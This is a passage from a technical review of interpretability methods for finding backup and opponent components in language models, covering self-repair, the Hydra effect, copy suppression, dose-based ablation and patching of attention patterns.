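where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives token *i*, and *v̄* is the average change weighted by those probabilities. This is the variance of the logit change. Suppose only two names are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If an ablation lowers the first name's logit by 2 and leaves the second alone, *E* is 0.64. If it lowers both by 2, the probabilities stay the same and *E* is 0.

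The paper uses a small constructed model to show why the second measurement is necessary. Let *q* be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and let the output be *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *b* is the activation of a backup. In the intact model, *b* is 1 but is multiplied by zero, so ablating the backup has no effect and the output has zero gradient with respect to *b*. The same is true of a useless component with activation 1, so no score computed from the activation, ablation effect and gradient in the intact model can distinguish the two. After the primary set is removed, the output equals *b*.

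Multiplying out the expression gives *q* + *b* − *qb*, which is the OR function again. The constructed backup is always active and seems dormant only because of how the model reads it. In that respect, it is closer to overdetermination than to a rock that arrives late.

The growth in a candidate's effect also includes interactions among more than two components. Before *E* reduces it to a single number, the change in the candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of the candidate's interactions with every subset of the primary set. With three name movers, these interactions involve three pairs, three triples and one group of four, counting the candidate. The method obtains this sum without measuring the seven terms separately, though terms of opposite sign can cancel.

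To test the method, the researchers supplied the three name movers and checked how well different scores ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. The scale is the one used earlier, with 0.5 for chance:

| Score used for the ranking | Recovery of the backups |
|---|---|
| Size of effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
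| Growth in size of effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the right name over the wrong one | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Replacing *E* with the ordinary squared length of the logit change still gives 0.905. The method in the last row resembles the way Wang and colleagues originally found the backups. It does slightly better than conditional co-ablation, but it requires knowing which two answers to compare, whereas conditional co-ablation uses the whole output distribution.

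Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so a score of 0.941 can still leave several heads that are not backups near the top of the list. Average precision, which gives more weight to the first few places, was 0.557. That is far better than the 0.098 of the best intact-model score, but the heads at the top of the list still need testing.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average recovery of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so general disruption does not explain the result.

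They next tested whether adding the heads they found would make the circuit more complete. A circuit is incomplete here if removing some of its heads affects it differently than removing the same heads affects the full model. They removed the name movers from both and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced this to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups and 0.50 after adding random heads.

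Ranking heads only by their effect after the knockout produced an even lower figure, 0.18, but those heads do not appear to perform the repair. With the name movers removed, holding these eight heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by only a further 0.03. Doing the same to the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, and doing so to the documented backups lowered it by 0.57. A set of heads can therefore make a circuit's response look right without including the components that take over.

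Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The paper compared the scores with measured repair in twelve cases, covering name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. The scores and measured repair agreed in direction in eleven cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the induction heads that the method selected completed a circuit better than adding random heads, but in three of them it did no better than adding the next-strongest induction heads.

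Scoring requires two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 passes over the prompts in this case. On one GPU with 48 prompts, it took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

The main limitation is that the researcher must already know what to remove. The method can also miss backups that are themselves redundant. If either of two backups could take over completely, removing one after the knockout leaves the other, and neither score grows. Because *E* squares the changes, a head whose growing effect works against the right answer can also rank as highly as one that supports it.

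### Combining noising and denoising

A search for backups doesn't need a primary set if it uses the corrupted prompt to create the second state. Denoising detects the OR edges that noising misses, and Chen and colleagues used this difference to label edges as AND, OR or additive. Comparing noising and denoising results can also be used to look for redundancy across a whole circuit at once.

One method runs the noising and denoising searches in parallel and chooses edges that do well on the two tests combined. It works with several standard search algorithms and roughly doubles the computation they need. Among these algorithms, testing edges one at a time is slow because edges far outnumber heads, while a gradient approximation can score all the edges with a few passes.

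A search that removes edges one by one using only noising will keep just one of two redundant edges into an OR gate. Removing the first edge changes nothing, so the search discards it. The second edge is now essential, so the search keeps it. Which edge remains in the finished circuit depends on the order in which the search tests them.

Chen and colleagues measured this arbitrariness by repeating searches with 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, circuits from greedy noising searches differed from one another by about 22 more edges, on average, than circuits from the combined search did. For a method that learns which edges to keep, the gap was about 90 edges. Removing the edges found by the combined search also damaged the model's performance more, as expected if that search had captured more of the alternatives.

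Chen and colleagues' method did not make the circuits better at reproducing the behaviour on their own, and they accept that this limits the practical case for it. One edge into each OR gate is enough to sustain a behaviour, so a circuit can score well without the others. The other edges matter for switching the behaviour off, because every edge into the gate must then be removed.

These OR edges may also be an example of the overdetermination that was missing in 2024. Removing one edge changes only the receiving component's input. The component that sends the second edge keeps producing the same output, so the removal cannot have recruited it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chen and colleagues measured the effect at the model's final output, and components after the receiver may have compensated.

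The combined search cannot detect an edge that carries the same signal on both prompts. It can also miss a backup that responds only when the primary component is inactive, because in a corrupted run the primary component is usually still active and carrying the wrong information. If the search finds no OR edges, it has detected no redundancy in the information that differs between the two prompts, but this result provides little evidence about how the model would respond to losing a component altogether.

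### Averaging over many states

Noising and denoising each measure a component's effect in one setting. A more thorough approach is to measure the effect with many combinations of other components intact and take the average. The Shapley value is this kind of average. It comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the parts of a neural network.

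Let *V*(*T*) be the model's performance when only the components in *T* are intact. Imagine restoring *n* components one at a time, in some order *R*, and let *P*ᵢ(*R*) be the set restored before component *i*. The Shapley value of *i* is its average effect on being restored, over all *n*! possible orders:

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ_R [*V*(*P*ᵢ(*R*) ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*P*ᵢ(*R*))].

With two components there are only two orders. In the OR circuit, restoring *A* first raises the output from 0 to 1, and restoring it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The other two toy circuits give the same result:

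| Circuit | *A*'s effect with *B* intact | *A*'s effect with *B* ablated | Shapley value of *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value therefore detects a redundant component that single ablation would miss, but it does not show that the component is redundant. That information is in the difference between the first two columns, which averaging discards. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values cannot show whether two units overlap, and suggest analysing pairs as a further step.

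The calculation also takes a lot of compute. With n components, each has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of the others, so researchers sample the orders. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders for the 256 experts (specialised subnetworks) in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each token through only a few of them. This took almost nine days on one GPU, even with the model's weights compressed to four bits.

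Evidence for redundancy in Mixtral comes from removing groups of experts. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 14%, about as much as removing one important expert. This could mean that the model has many backups, or that it has many experts these problems don't need.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, offer a cheaper average, and they apply it to whole routes through a network. They start from a baseline input, such as a black image, and move gradually to the real one. At each step they multiply together the sensitivities along a route, which show how strongly each unit responds to the one before it. Adding these products up over all the steps gives the route's contribution:

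*C* = ∫₀¹ (∂*A*ᴸ/∂*A*ᴸ⁻¹) ⋯ (∂*A*¹/∂*A*⁰)(∂*A*⁰/∂*α*) d*α*.

Here *A*⁰ is the input unit where the route begins, *A*ᴸ is the output, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

Their example is a network that computes *d* = *a* + *b* − *ab*, which is OR when the inputs are 0 or 1. Each input has a direct route to *d* and another through a unit *c* that handles the product. Take a baseline of zero, so that both inputs grow in proportion to *α*. Along the route from *a* through *c*, the output's sensitivity to *a* is −*αb*. Multiplying by *a* and adding up from *α* = 0 to 1 gives −*ab*/2. When both inputs are 1, the four routes compare as follows:

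| Route | Effect of removing only this route | Effect of keeping only this route | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* → *d* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* → *d* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* → *c* → *d* | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| *b* → *c* → *d* | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The true output is 1, and only the last column adds up to it. *a*'s two routes sum to 0.5, the same as its Shapley value in the OR circuit. Unlike the total, the separate routes show a positive direct contribution partly cancelled by a negative one that depends on *b*. This could help distinguish a component that does nothing from one whose effects cancel.

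The match with the Shapley value is exact in this example, but Liu and colleagues do not expect it to hold for nonlinear networks in general. The contributions also depend on the baseline. In the constructed model from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup's contribution is 0.5 if both it and the primary set are off at the baseline, and zero if the primary set stays on throughout.

Liu and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds the strongest routes without listing them all. In an image classifier with twelve layers of 128 neurons, it found the top 100,000 of about 10²⁸ routes in 11 minutes on a laptop. They tested it on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but not on language models. Storing the sensitivities between single neurons in just two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

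A component can score zero under either method and still matter. Its effects may cancel out if it helps in some settings and hurts in others, and a sampled Shapley value can miss a backup that matters only in a rare combination. The effects in each setting are more useful than their average for checking whether a particular component has a backup.

### When the search finds nothing

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched for backups and found none. They studied how models tell living from non-living things, using pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for something like "storm". Their metric was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred inanimate nouns.

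The researchers studied GPT-2 small and three newer models of three to four billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In each model, they looked for the smallest set of edges that would restore at least 85% of the gap between the two prompts when patched from the clean run into the corrupted one. They then deleted this circuit and repeated the search on the remaining edges. If the model had a second compact circuit for the task, the new search should have found it. The best set of edges it found restored less than 0.05% of the gap in every model.

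Since the circuits contained up to 13% of the grouped edges, deleting the circuits might also have removed the backups. Punzo and colleagues therefore repeated the test after deleting only the 20 most important edges. The best new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6% of the gap, little more than the damaged models achieved without any search.

They conclude that the edges they identified were necessary in these runs, and that no strong, compact backup appeared under their procedure. They do not rule out a backup spread over many edges, or one that would appear with different prompts or a different metric.

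The result is less informative about backups than it first seems, because edges outside the circuit under test kept their values from the corrupted prompt. The deleted circuit was therefore probably still pushing the model towards an inanimate noun, and a backup would have had to overcome that signal. The IOI backups, by contrast, appeared after Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers with an average that favoured neither name.

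The deleted edges also seem to have included the connection from the input to the first MLP, one of the most important in these models. This MLP appears to prepare information about the verb for later layers, so cutting the connection would deprive any later backup of that information. A more direct test would leave the early layers alone, set only the late components that favour one kind of noun to neutral values, and measure whether the effects of other late components grow. Running that test first on the IOI circuit, where the backups are known, would show whether it can find them.

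## Deciding whether an ablation recruited a backup or released an opponent

A component may contribute more to the right answer after an ablation because it is a backup that the ablation brought into use. Or it may already have been opposing the removed component, and the ablation left it with less to oppose. Its contribution rises in both cases, so comparing it before and after the ablation doesn't distinguish them.

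### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found signs of both recruited backups and released opponents in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a token's logit, excluding any influence on later components.

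*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports that when an attention layer with a large direct effect was ablated, one later attention layer often contributed much more, a response the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

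Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole reason.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why an ablation can't separate the two responses. A component outputs *x*, which equals *u* in the intact model, and the final output is *y* = *x* + *f*. Two choices of *f* leave *y* unchanged when *x* becomes 0:

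- Erasure: *f* = −*x*, so *y* is 0 before and after.
- Self-repair: *f* is 0 while *x* = *u*, and *u* otherwise, so *y* is *u* before and after.

Ablating the component has no effect under either erasure or self-repair. That result is accurate under erasure, because the component's contribution never reached the output, but misleading under self-repair, because the component supplied the entire output until its removal.

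### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out how one opponent, the negative name mover L10H7 in GPT-2 small, operates on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love". L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. It does much the same whenever the model is about to repeat a word from the prompt.

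The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the output remained.

In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary" and L10H7 suppresses "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, L10H7 has less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, measured how much each later head's contribution rose, and divided by the total rise. The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the rise. Much of the rest came from heads that had no large negative contribution in the intact model and began to support the right name after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues concluded that these backup heads use a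 different mechanism.

### Defining and measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after ablating a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it brings this to about 0. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula works for the logit difference, and the earlier figures for head L9H9 give −0.63 − (−2.99) = 2.36.

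The definition of self-repair covers every later change that offsets the loss, whatever its cause. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in models of several sizes and families, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed it. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. They thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all these results.

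One cause involves no other component. In Pythia-1B, each layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Some of these heads still showed self-repair. The normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

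Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the right token's logit is 15 (an invented figure), the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They call this a rough indication because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different fraction. The ratio also varies with the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Freezing the normalisation scale at its original value removes this cause of self-repair.

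Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer. Suppose one component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the first also removes the second's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. They call this anti-erasure. When they ablated head L30H8 in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that responded most were often ones that had been lowering the correct token's logit.

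However, the neurons that did the most repair varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, and these changes partly cancelled out.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, later ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI prompts and divided the resulting repair into three parts that add up to the total: the release of copy suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, these contributed 0.32, 0.51 and about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

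The mix of backup and released suppression depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models where the ablated heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the release of copy suppression made up for about 73% of the loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, it made up for just over 10%. The smallest model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest.

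Their second part does not measure recruited backups. It includes every component that failed their test for copy suppression, so it may contain opponents of other kinds. It also compares only two states, so a component that changes gradually can look the same as one that switches on.

### From ablation to dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* addressed this by varying how much of a signal it removed. It tested whether four models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, could judge short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. The paper identified a core of one or two neurons in each model. Swapping the core's activations between paired statements removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

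They then looked at directions downstream of the core, mostly single MLP neurons, to see how each one's contribution changed as the core's signal weakened. The dose scale is the one described earlier, with the core's ordinary activation at +1, its activation on the partner prompt at −1, and the midpoint at 0. For a core neuron with an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the experiment goes like this:

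1. Choose a dose. On the true statement, doses of +1, +½, 0 and −1 set the core to 5, 4.5, 4 and 3. On the false statement, the same doses set it to 3, 3.5, 4 and 5.
2. Run the false statement at that dose and record the activation of a downstream direction *r*.
3. Run the true statement at the same dose and record the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.
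4. Repeat step 3, but give *r* the activation recorded in step 2. The fall in the margin is *r*'s contribution at that dose, *E*(*λ*).

The second intervention measures the effect of *r* in a model already altered by the first. Both margins come from runs with the same core dose, so the damage to the core cancels out. The measure also includes *r*'s effects through later components, which direct effects leave out.

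Zero and mean ablation don't control the dose, which can be large. In the true/false data, mean ablation reached doses as far as 5.1 from the midpoint. On the same scale in IOI, the dose from mean-ablating L9H6 fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. Resampling doesn't control the dose any better. If the replacement comes from a balanced set of prompts for the same task, about half the draws leave the signal nearly unchanged and the other half reverse it.

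### A straight-line response

Between −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

*E*(*λ*) = own + slope × *λ*.

The first term is *r*'s contribution at dose 0. At that dose, the core has the same activation on both statements, so any difference in *r* must come from another route. The slope measures how strongly *r* responds to the core. If the slope is negative, *r* supports the right answer more (or opposes it less) as the core's signal weakens, and the researchers call *r* a counterweight. If the slope is positive, *r* reinforces the core, and they call it a relay.

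For true statements, neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an own term of −0.40 and a slope of −0.40. The line therefore predicts contributions of −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 at dose 0 and about 0 at dose −1. The measured contributions were −0.77 in the intact model and +0.02 at dose −1. Removing the core's signal would raise this neuron's contribution by about 0.4, which could be mistaken for recruitment, but the neuron would still oppose the right answer.

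Of the 81 downstream directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The median error at these held-out doses was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

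The fixed weights partly predict the strength of the response. For each direction, the researchers measured how closely the vector the core writes matches the vectors the direction reads. Closer matches went with larger slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests the connection existed before any intervention. But the match does not predict the slope's sign. It also correlates about as well with the direction's contribution in the intact model, so it isn't specific to the slope.

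For the IOI test, the researchers used L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and examined ten heads in the next two layers. Seven followed a line with a negative slope. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The researchers list five of the seven as backup name movers. Two other backups, L10H1 and L10H6, had no measurable slope.

The remaining head, L11H10, had a curved response. It seems to read the core largely through L10H7, whose response was changing at the same time. With L10H7 set to the same dose as the core, L11H10's response became nearly linear.

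The IOI result depends somewhat on the analysis. Without the intact model's measurements, two of the ten heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one head that the core cannot reach appeared to have a reliable slope. With the reference activations used in the true/false experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

### Is this the single explanation?

The researchers present this as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely, but their data support the narrower claim that many components respond gradually to an upstream signal.

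Normalisation is still a separate cause. The researchers checked its influence on one prominent direction in each of three models, and it explained at most 4.5% of the change. Normalisation also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one. But their intervention replaces the core's activation with another value instead of deleting it, so the residual stream may not shrink. They acknowledge that the check does not carry over to deletion, the intervention Rushing and Nanda used when they found the effect.

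The choice of directions limits the result further. The researchers picked only directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, which excluded components with no readable vocabulary. In Qwen, they tested 22 of the 6,310 directions that qualified. The ratio of 52 to 16 therefore doesn't show how common counterweights are. Apart from IOI, the evidence comes from one kind of true/false judgement.

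The law also holds only within the natural range. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses flatten, and only ten of the 68 directions continue to follow their fitted lines. Zero ablation often falls outside this range, so the slope cannot be used to predict how much repair it will produce.

The held-out doses also don't rule out a switch. A component could contribute nothing from dose +1 to 0, then contribute steadily more until it reached 1 at dose −1. A line fitted at +1, 0 and −1 would miss its values at the two half doses by only 8% of its range, close to the experiment's median error of 9%. A quadratic curve through the three fitted doses predicted the held-out averages better than the line did, with about a sixth of the squared error. The researchers accept that their test shows the response is smooth but doesn't establish that it is linear.

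The IOI heads are better evidence against a switch at dose 0. Such a switch would produce a quadratic term nearly as large as the linear term, but in nine of the ten heads the quadratic term was at most 0.57 times the size of the linear term.

Even a straight line would not show that a component had been an opponent. In the constructed model from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the output was *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the primary set and *b* is a backup that stays at 1. The backup therefore contributes 1 − *q*. If *q* falls from 1 to 0 as the dose *λ* goes from +1 to −1, that contribution is 0.5 − 0.5*λ*, a straight line with a negative slope. The backup would count as a counterweight, even though it never lowers the output.

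Something similar seems to happen in a real model. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of the Mistral model has an own term of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. According to its line, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model, rising to 0.095 at dose 0 and 0.188 at dose −1. It looks more like a backup that comes in gradually than a released opponent.

The IOI backups also supported the correct name before anyone removed the name movers, while L10H7 lowered that name's logit. All of these heads can have negative slopes, but only L10H7 fits the description of an opponent.

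### Checking for a switch

Telling these cases apart takes both the contribution in the intact model and the shape of the response:

| Contribution at dose +1 | Change as the dose falls | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Rises steadily towards zero | Opponent losing its target |
| Near zero or positive | Rises steadily | Backup that responds gradually |
| Near zero | Stays flat, then rises past a threshold | Backup that switches on |
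| Positive | Falls steadily | Relay of the core's signal |

Dose 0 is the best dose for checking whether a component supplies the answer by another route, because an opponent can appear to help at negative doses. If the name movers are promoting "John" when the right answer is "Mary", a head that suppresses whatever they promote will lower "John" and so raise the logit difference, even though it has not started copying "Mary".

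Three doses are too few to find a threshold. A practical version of the check would be:

1. Select prompt pairs that the model answers correctly on both sides and on which the core's two activations clearly differ.
2. Measure each candidate's contribution at nine doses, from +1 to −1 in steps of ¼.
3. Fit a straight line and a hinge (flat up to a threshold, then sloping) to five of the doses, and compare their predictions at the other four.
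4. Plot individual prompt pairs as well as the average.
5. Include a component that comes before the core. Its slope should be zero.

Both prompts of a pair can share the dosed runs, so each dose takes two runs plus two more for each candidate. Testing ten candidates at nine doses takes 198 runs per pair.

Step 4 matters because averaging can hide a switch. If the threshold is at +½ for some prompts and −½ for others, the average rises gradually even though each prompt's response bends sharply. The lines in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* are averages over several hundred pairs, and Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies greatly between tokens.

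L11H10 shows that a bend does not prove a component is a switch either. Before calling a candidate a switch, it is worth setting any other strongly responding component that lies between it and the core to the same dose, and freezing the final normalisation.

A flat response does not rule out a head that starts copying only when no other head is copying a name. Such a head might not respond to this experiment, because the name movers continue to output name information at every dose. L10H1 and L10H6 could be heads of this kind, particularly as the third name mover, L10H0, could still act. Ablating all three name movers with the normalisation frozen would test this. If either head then began to support the right name, it would be a candidate for this kind of head.

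## Telling components that route information from components that supply it

Finding every component that affects an answer, including backups and opponents, does not show which of them produced the information behind the answer. In the chain from earlier, patching the source has the same effect as patching the messenger, whatever the two components compute and whatever the metric. This is because corrupting the source makes the messenger produce exactly the activation it has in the corrupted run. Measuring the effects more carefully therefore cannot distinguish the two components.

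Real circuits are rarely this simple, and the complications often make a component that routes information look more important than the components that supply it. Suppose four neurons each supply a quarter of a signal, and one head averages their activations and passes the result to the output. If each activation goes from 0 to 1, patching one neuron moves the output by 0.25 and patching the head moves it by 1. A search that keeps only components with effects above 0.3 will find the head but none of the neurons.

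Depth also isn't enough to distinguish a source from a component that routes its information. The source must come first, but an earlier component with the same effect could be another router. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, found a routing component without finding its source. The prompts gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a passage in some language and a table matching languages to symbols, and asked for the passage's symbol. Mazaheri patched in activations from a prompt with a passage in another language and measured how much that language rose in a readout from later layers. At the position of the question, patching the attention output of layer 39 had 85% as much effect as patching the whole residual stream there. None of the MLPs Mazaheri tested in those middle layers contributed. Attention therefore brings the language to that position, presumably from the passage,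 but patching the route from the passage did not transfer the other language.

### The dispute over where models keep facts

The best-known argument about this problem concerns factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored one clean activation at a time. The activations that did the most to recover the answer were in middle MLP layers at the subject's last token and in late attention layers at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs look up the fact and that attention later copies it to the end. In support, they changed the model's answer by editing the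 weights of a single middle MLP layer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing could predict the best layer to edit. Tracing was almost no help, and edits also worked in layers where it had found little. It helped slightly in one variant of the task, where the edit had to produce the true answer from a noised subject. That variant is very close to the tracing experiment, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

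The chain explains how a layer can score well in tracing without being a special place to edit. The fact may already have arrived there. An edit can overwrite the signal at any point where later layers will still read it, so it doesn't have to change the weights that first produced the fact. Hase and colleagues' result therefore means that a successful edit at the traced layer is weak evidence that the layer stores the fact, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored elsewhere.

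Later accounts divided recall into more steps. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions to see when information moved. They proposed that early MLPs add many attributes to the subject's last token, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the attribute that fits. Those heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so some of them supply part of the answer as well as routing it. Zhang and Nanda found that noise exaggerates the peak in the middle layers, so the original evidence looks weaker. The mismatch between recall and editing is also not universal, since the two agreed closely in the text-diffusion model LLaDA.

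### Patching the pattern, then the whole output

An attention head can matter because its attention pattern selects the right position or because its value vectors carry the content at that position. Replacing the head's whole output changes both at once.

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) separated components that route information from components that supply it. They studied looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In one task, a walk on a graph, the prompt lists ten nodes, each with an arrow to its successor, and the model must name the node reached after a given number of steps.

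Suppose that in run 1 the walk has reached C, and the graph contains C → D, so the next answer is D. In run 2 the walk has reached A, and the graph contains A → B and C → E, so the next answer is B. The researchers patched one head in run 2, first replacing only its pattern and then its whole output:

| Pattern | Values | What the head reads | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | Run 2 | A's successor in run 2's graph | B |
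| Run 1 | Run 2 | C's successor in run 2's graph | E |
| Run 1 | Run 1 | C's successor in run 1's graph | D |

The pattern patch changed the answer from B to E in 77.8% of cases, and the output patch changed it from B to D in 80.9%. In Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that had to track a letter as it passed from person to person, the corresponding rates for sixteen heads were 71.1% and 93.8%.

The answer E is the most informative result because it is wrong in both runs. Run 1 contains no arrow from C to E, so the patch that produced E can only have transferred where the head attends. The head had read D from run 1's prompt, but a researcher who used only the output patch would have seen it produce D and might have concluded that the head supplies D.

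The effects of the pattern and the values don't simply add. If *α* is the pattern and *V* the values, the full change in the head's output is

*α*₁*V*₁ − *α*₂*V*₂ = (*α*₁ − *α*₂)*V*₂ + *α*₂(*V*₁ − *V*₂) + (*α*₁ − *α*₂)(*V*₁ − *V*₂).

The three terms are the effect of changing only the pattern, the effect of changing only the values, and their interaction. Changing only the values should make the head read A's successor in run 1's graph, which might be F. Neither change alone gives D, so it makes little sense to ask what share of D comes from the pattern.

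Wu and colleagues also compared runs on the same prompt with and without a learned adjustment to the model's internal state that steered its next steps. On eight-step questions, Ouro answered 251 of 256 correctly with the adjustment and none without it. Copying only the attention patterns of the sixteen heads into the unadjusted run produced 248 correct answers. Copying only the values produced no correct answers, nor did using patterns from an unrelated graph, patterns from the wrong loop or a comparison set of heads. In the graph models, copying the patterns raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% under the full adjustment, so other parts of the state also mattered.

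A pattern patch shows that a head selects which position to read from, but not how the content got there. An earlier layer may already have combined the start and end of C's arrow at one position before the head reads it. Finding that step would require running the same test on the earlier layer.

### Patching queries, keys and values

The attention pattern depends on queries and keys, and patching them separately shows what determines the choice. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this method in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text. Each image was a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. Questions took the form "What is the letter inside the star?"

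They paired a source run with a target run that had a different image and asked about a different shape. Suppose the source asks about the heart and the target about the star. The researchers arranged the letters so that each kind of information a patch might move would produce a different answer in the target run:

- If the patch moves the source's request, the target gives the letter in its own heart.
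- If it moves the source's layout, the target looks in the panel where the source image has its star, and gives its own letter from there.
- If it moves a pointer to the source's chosen panel, the target gives its own letter from that panel.
- If it moves the finished answer, the target gives the source's letter.

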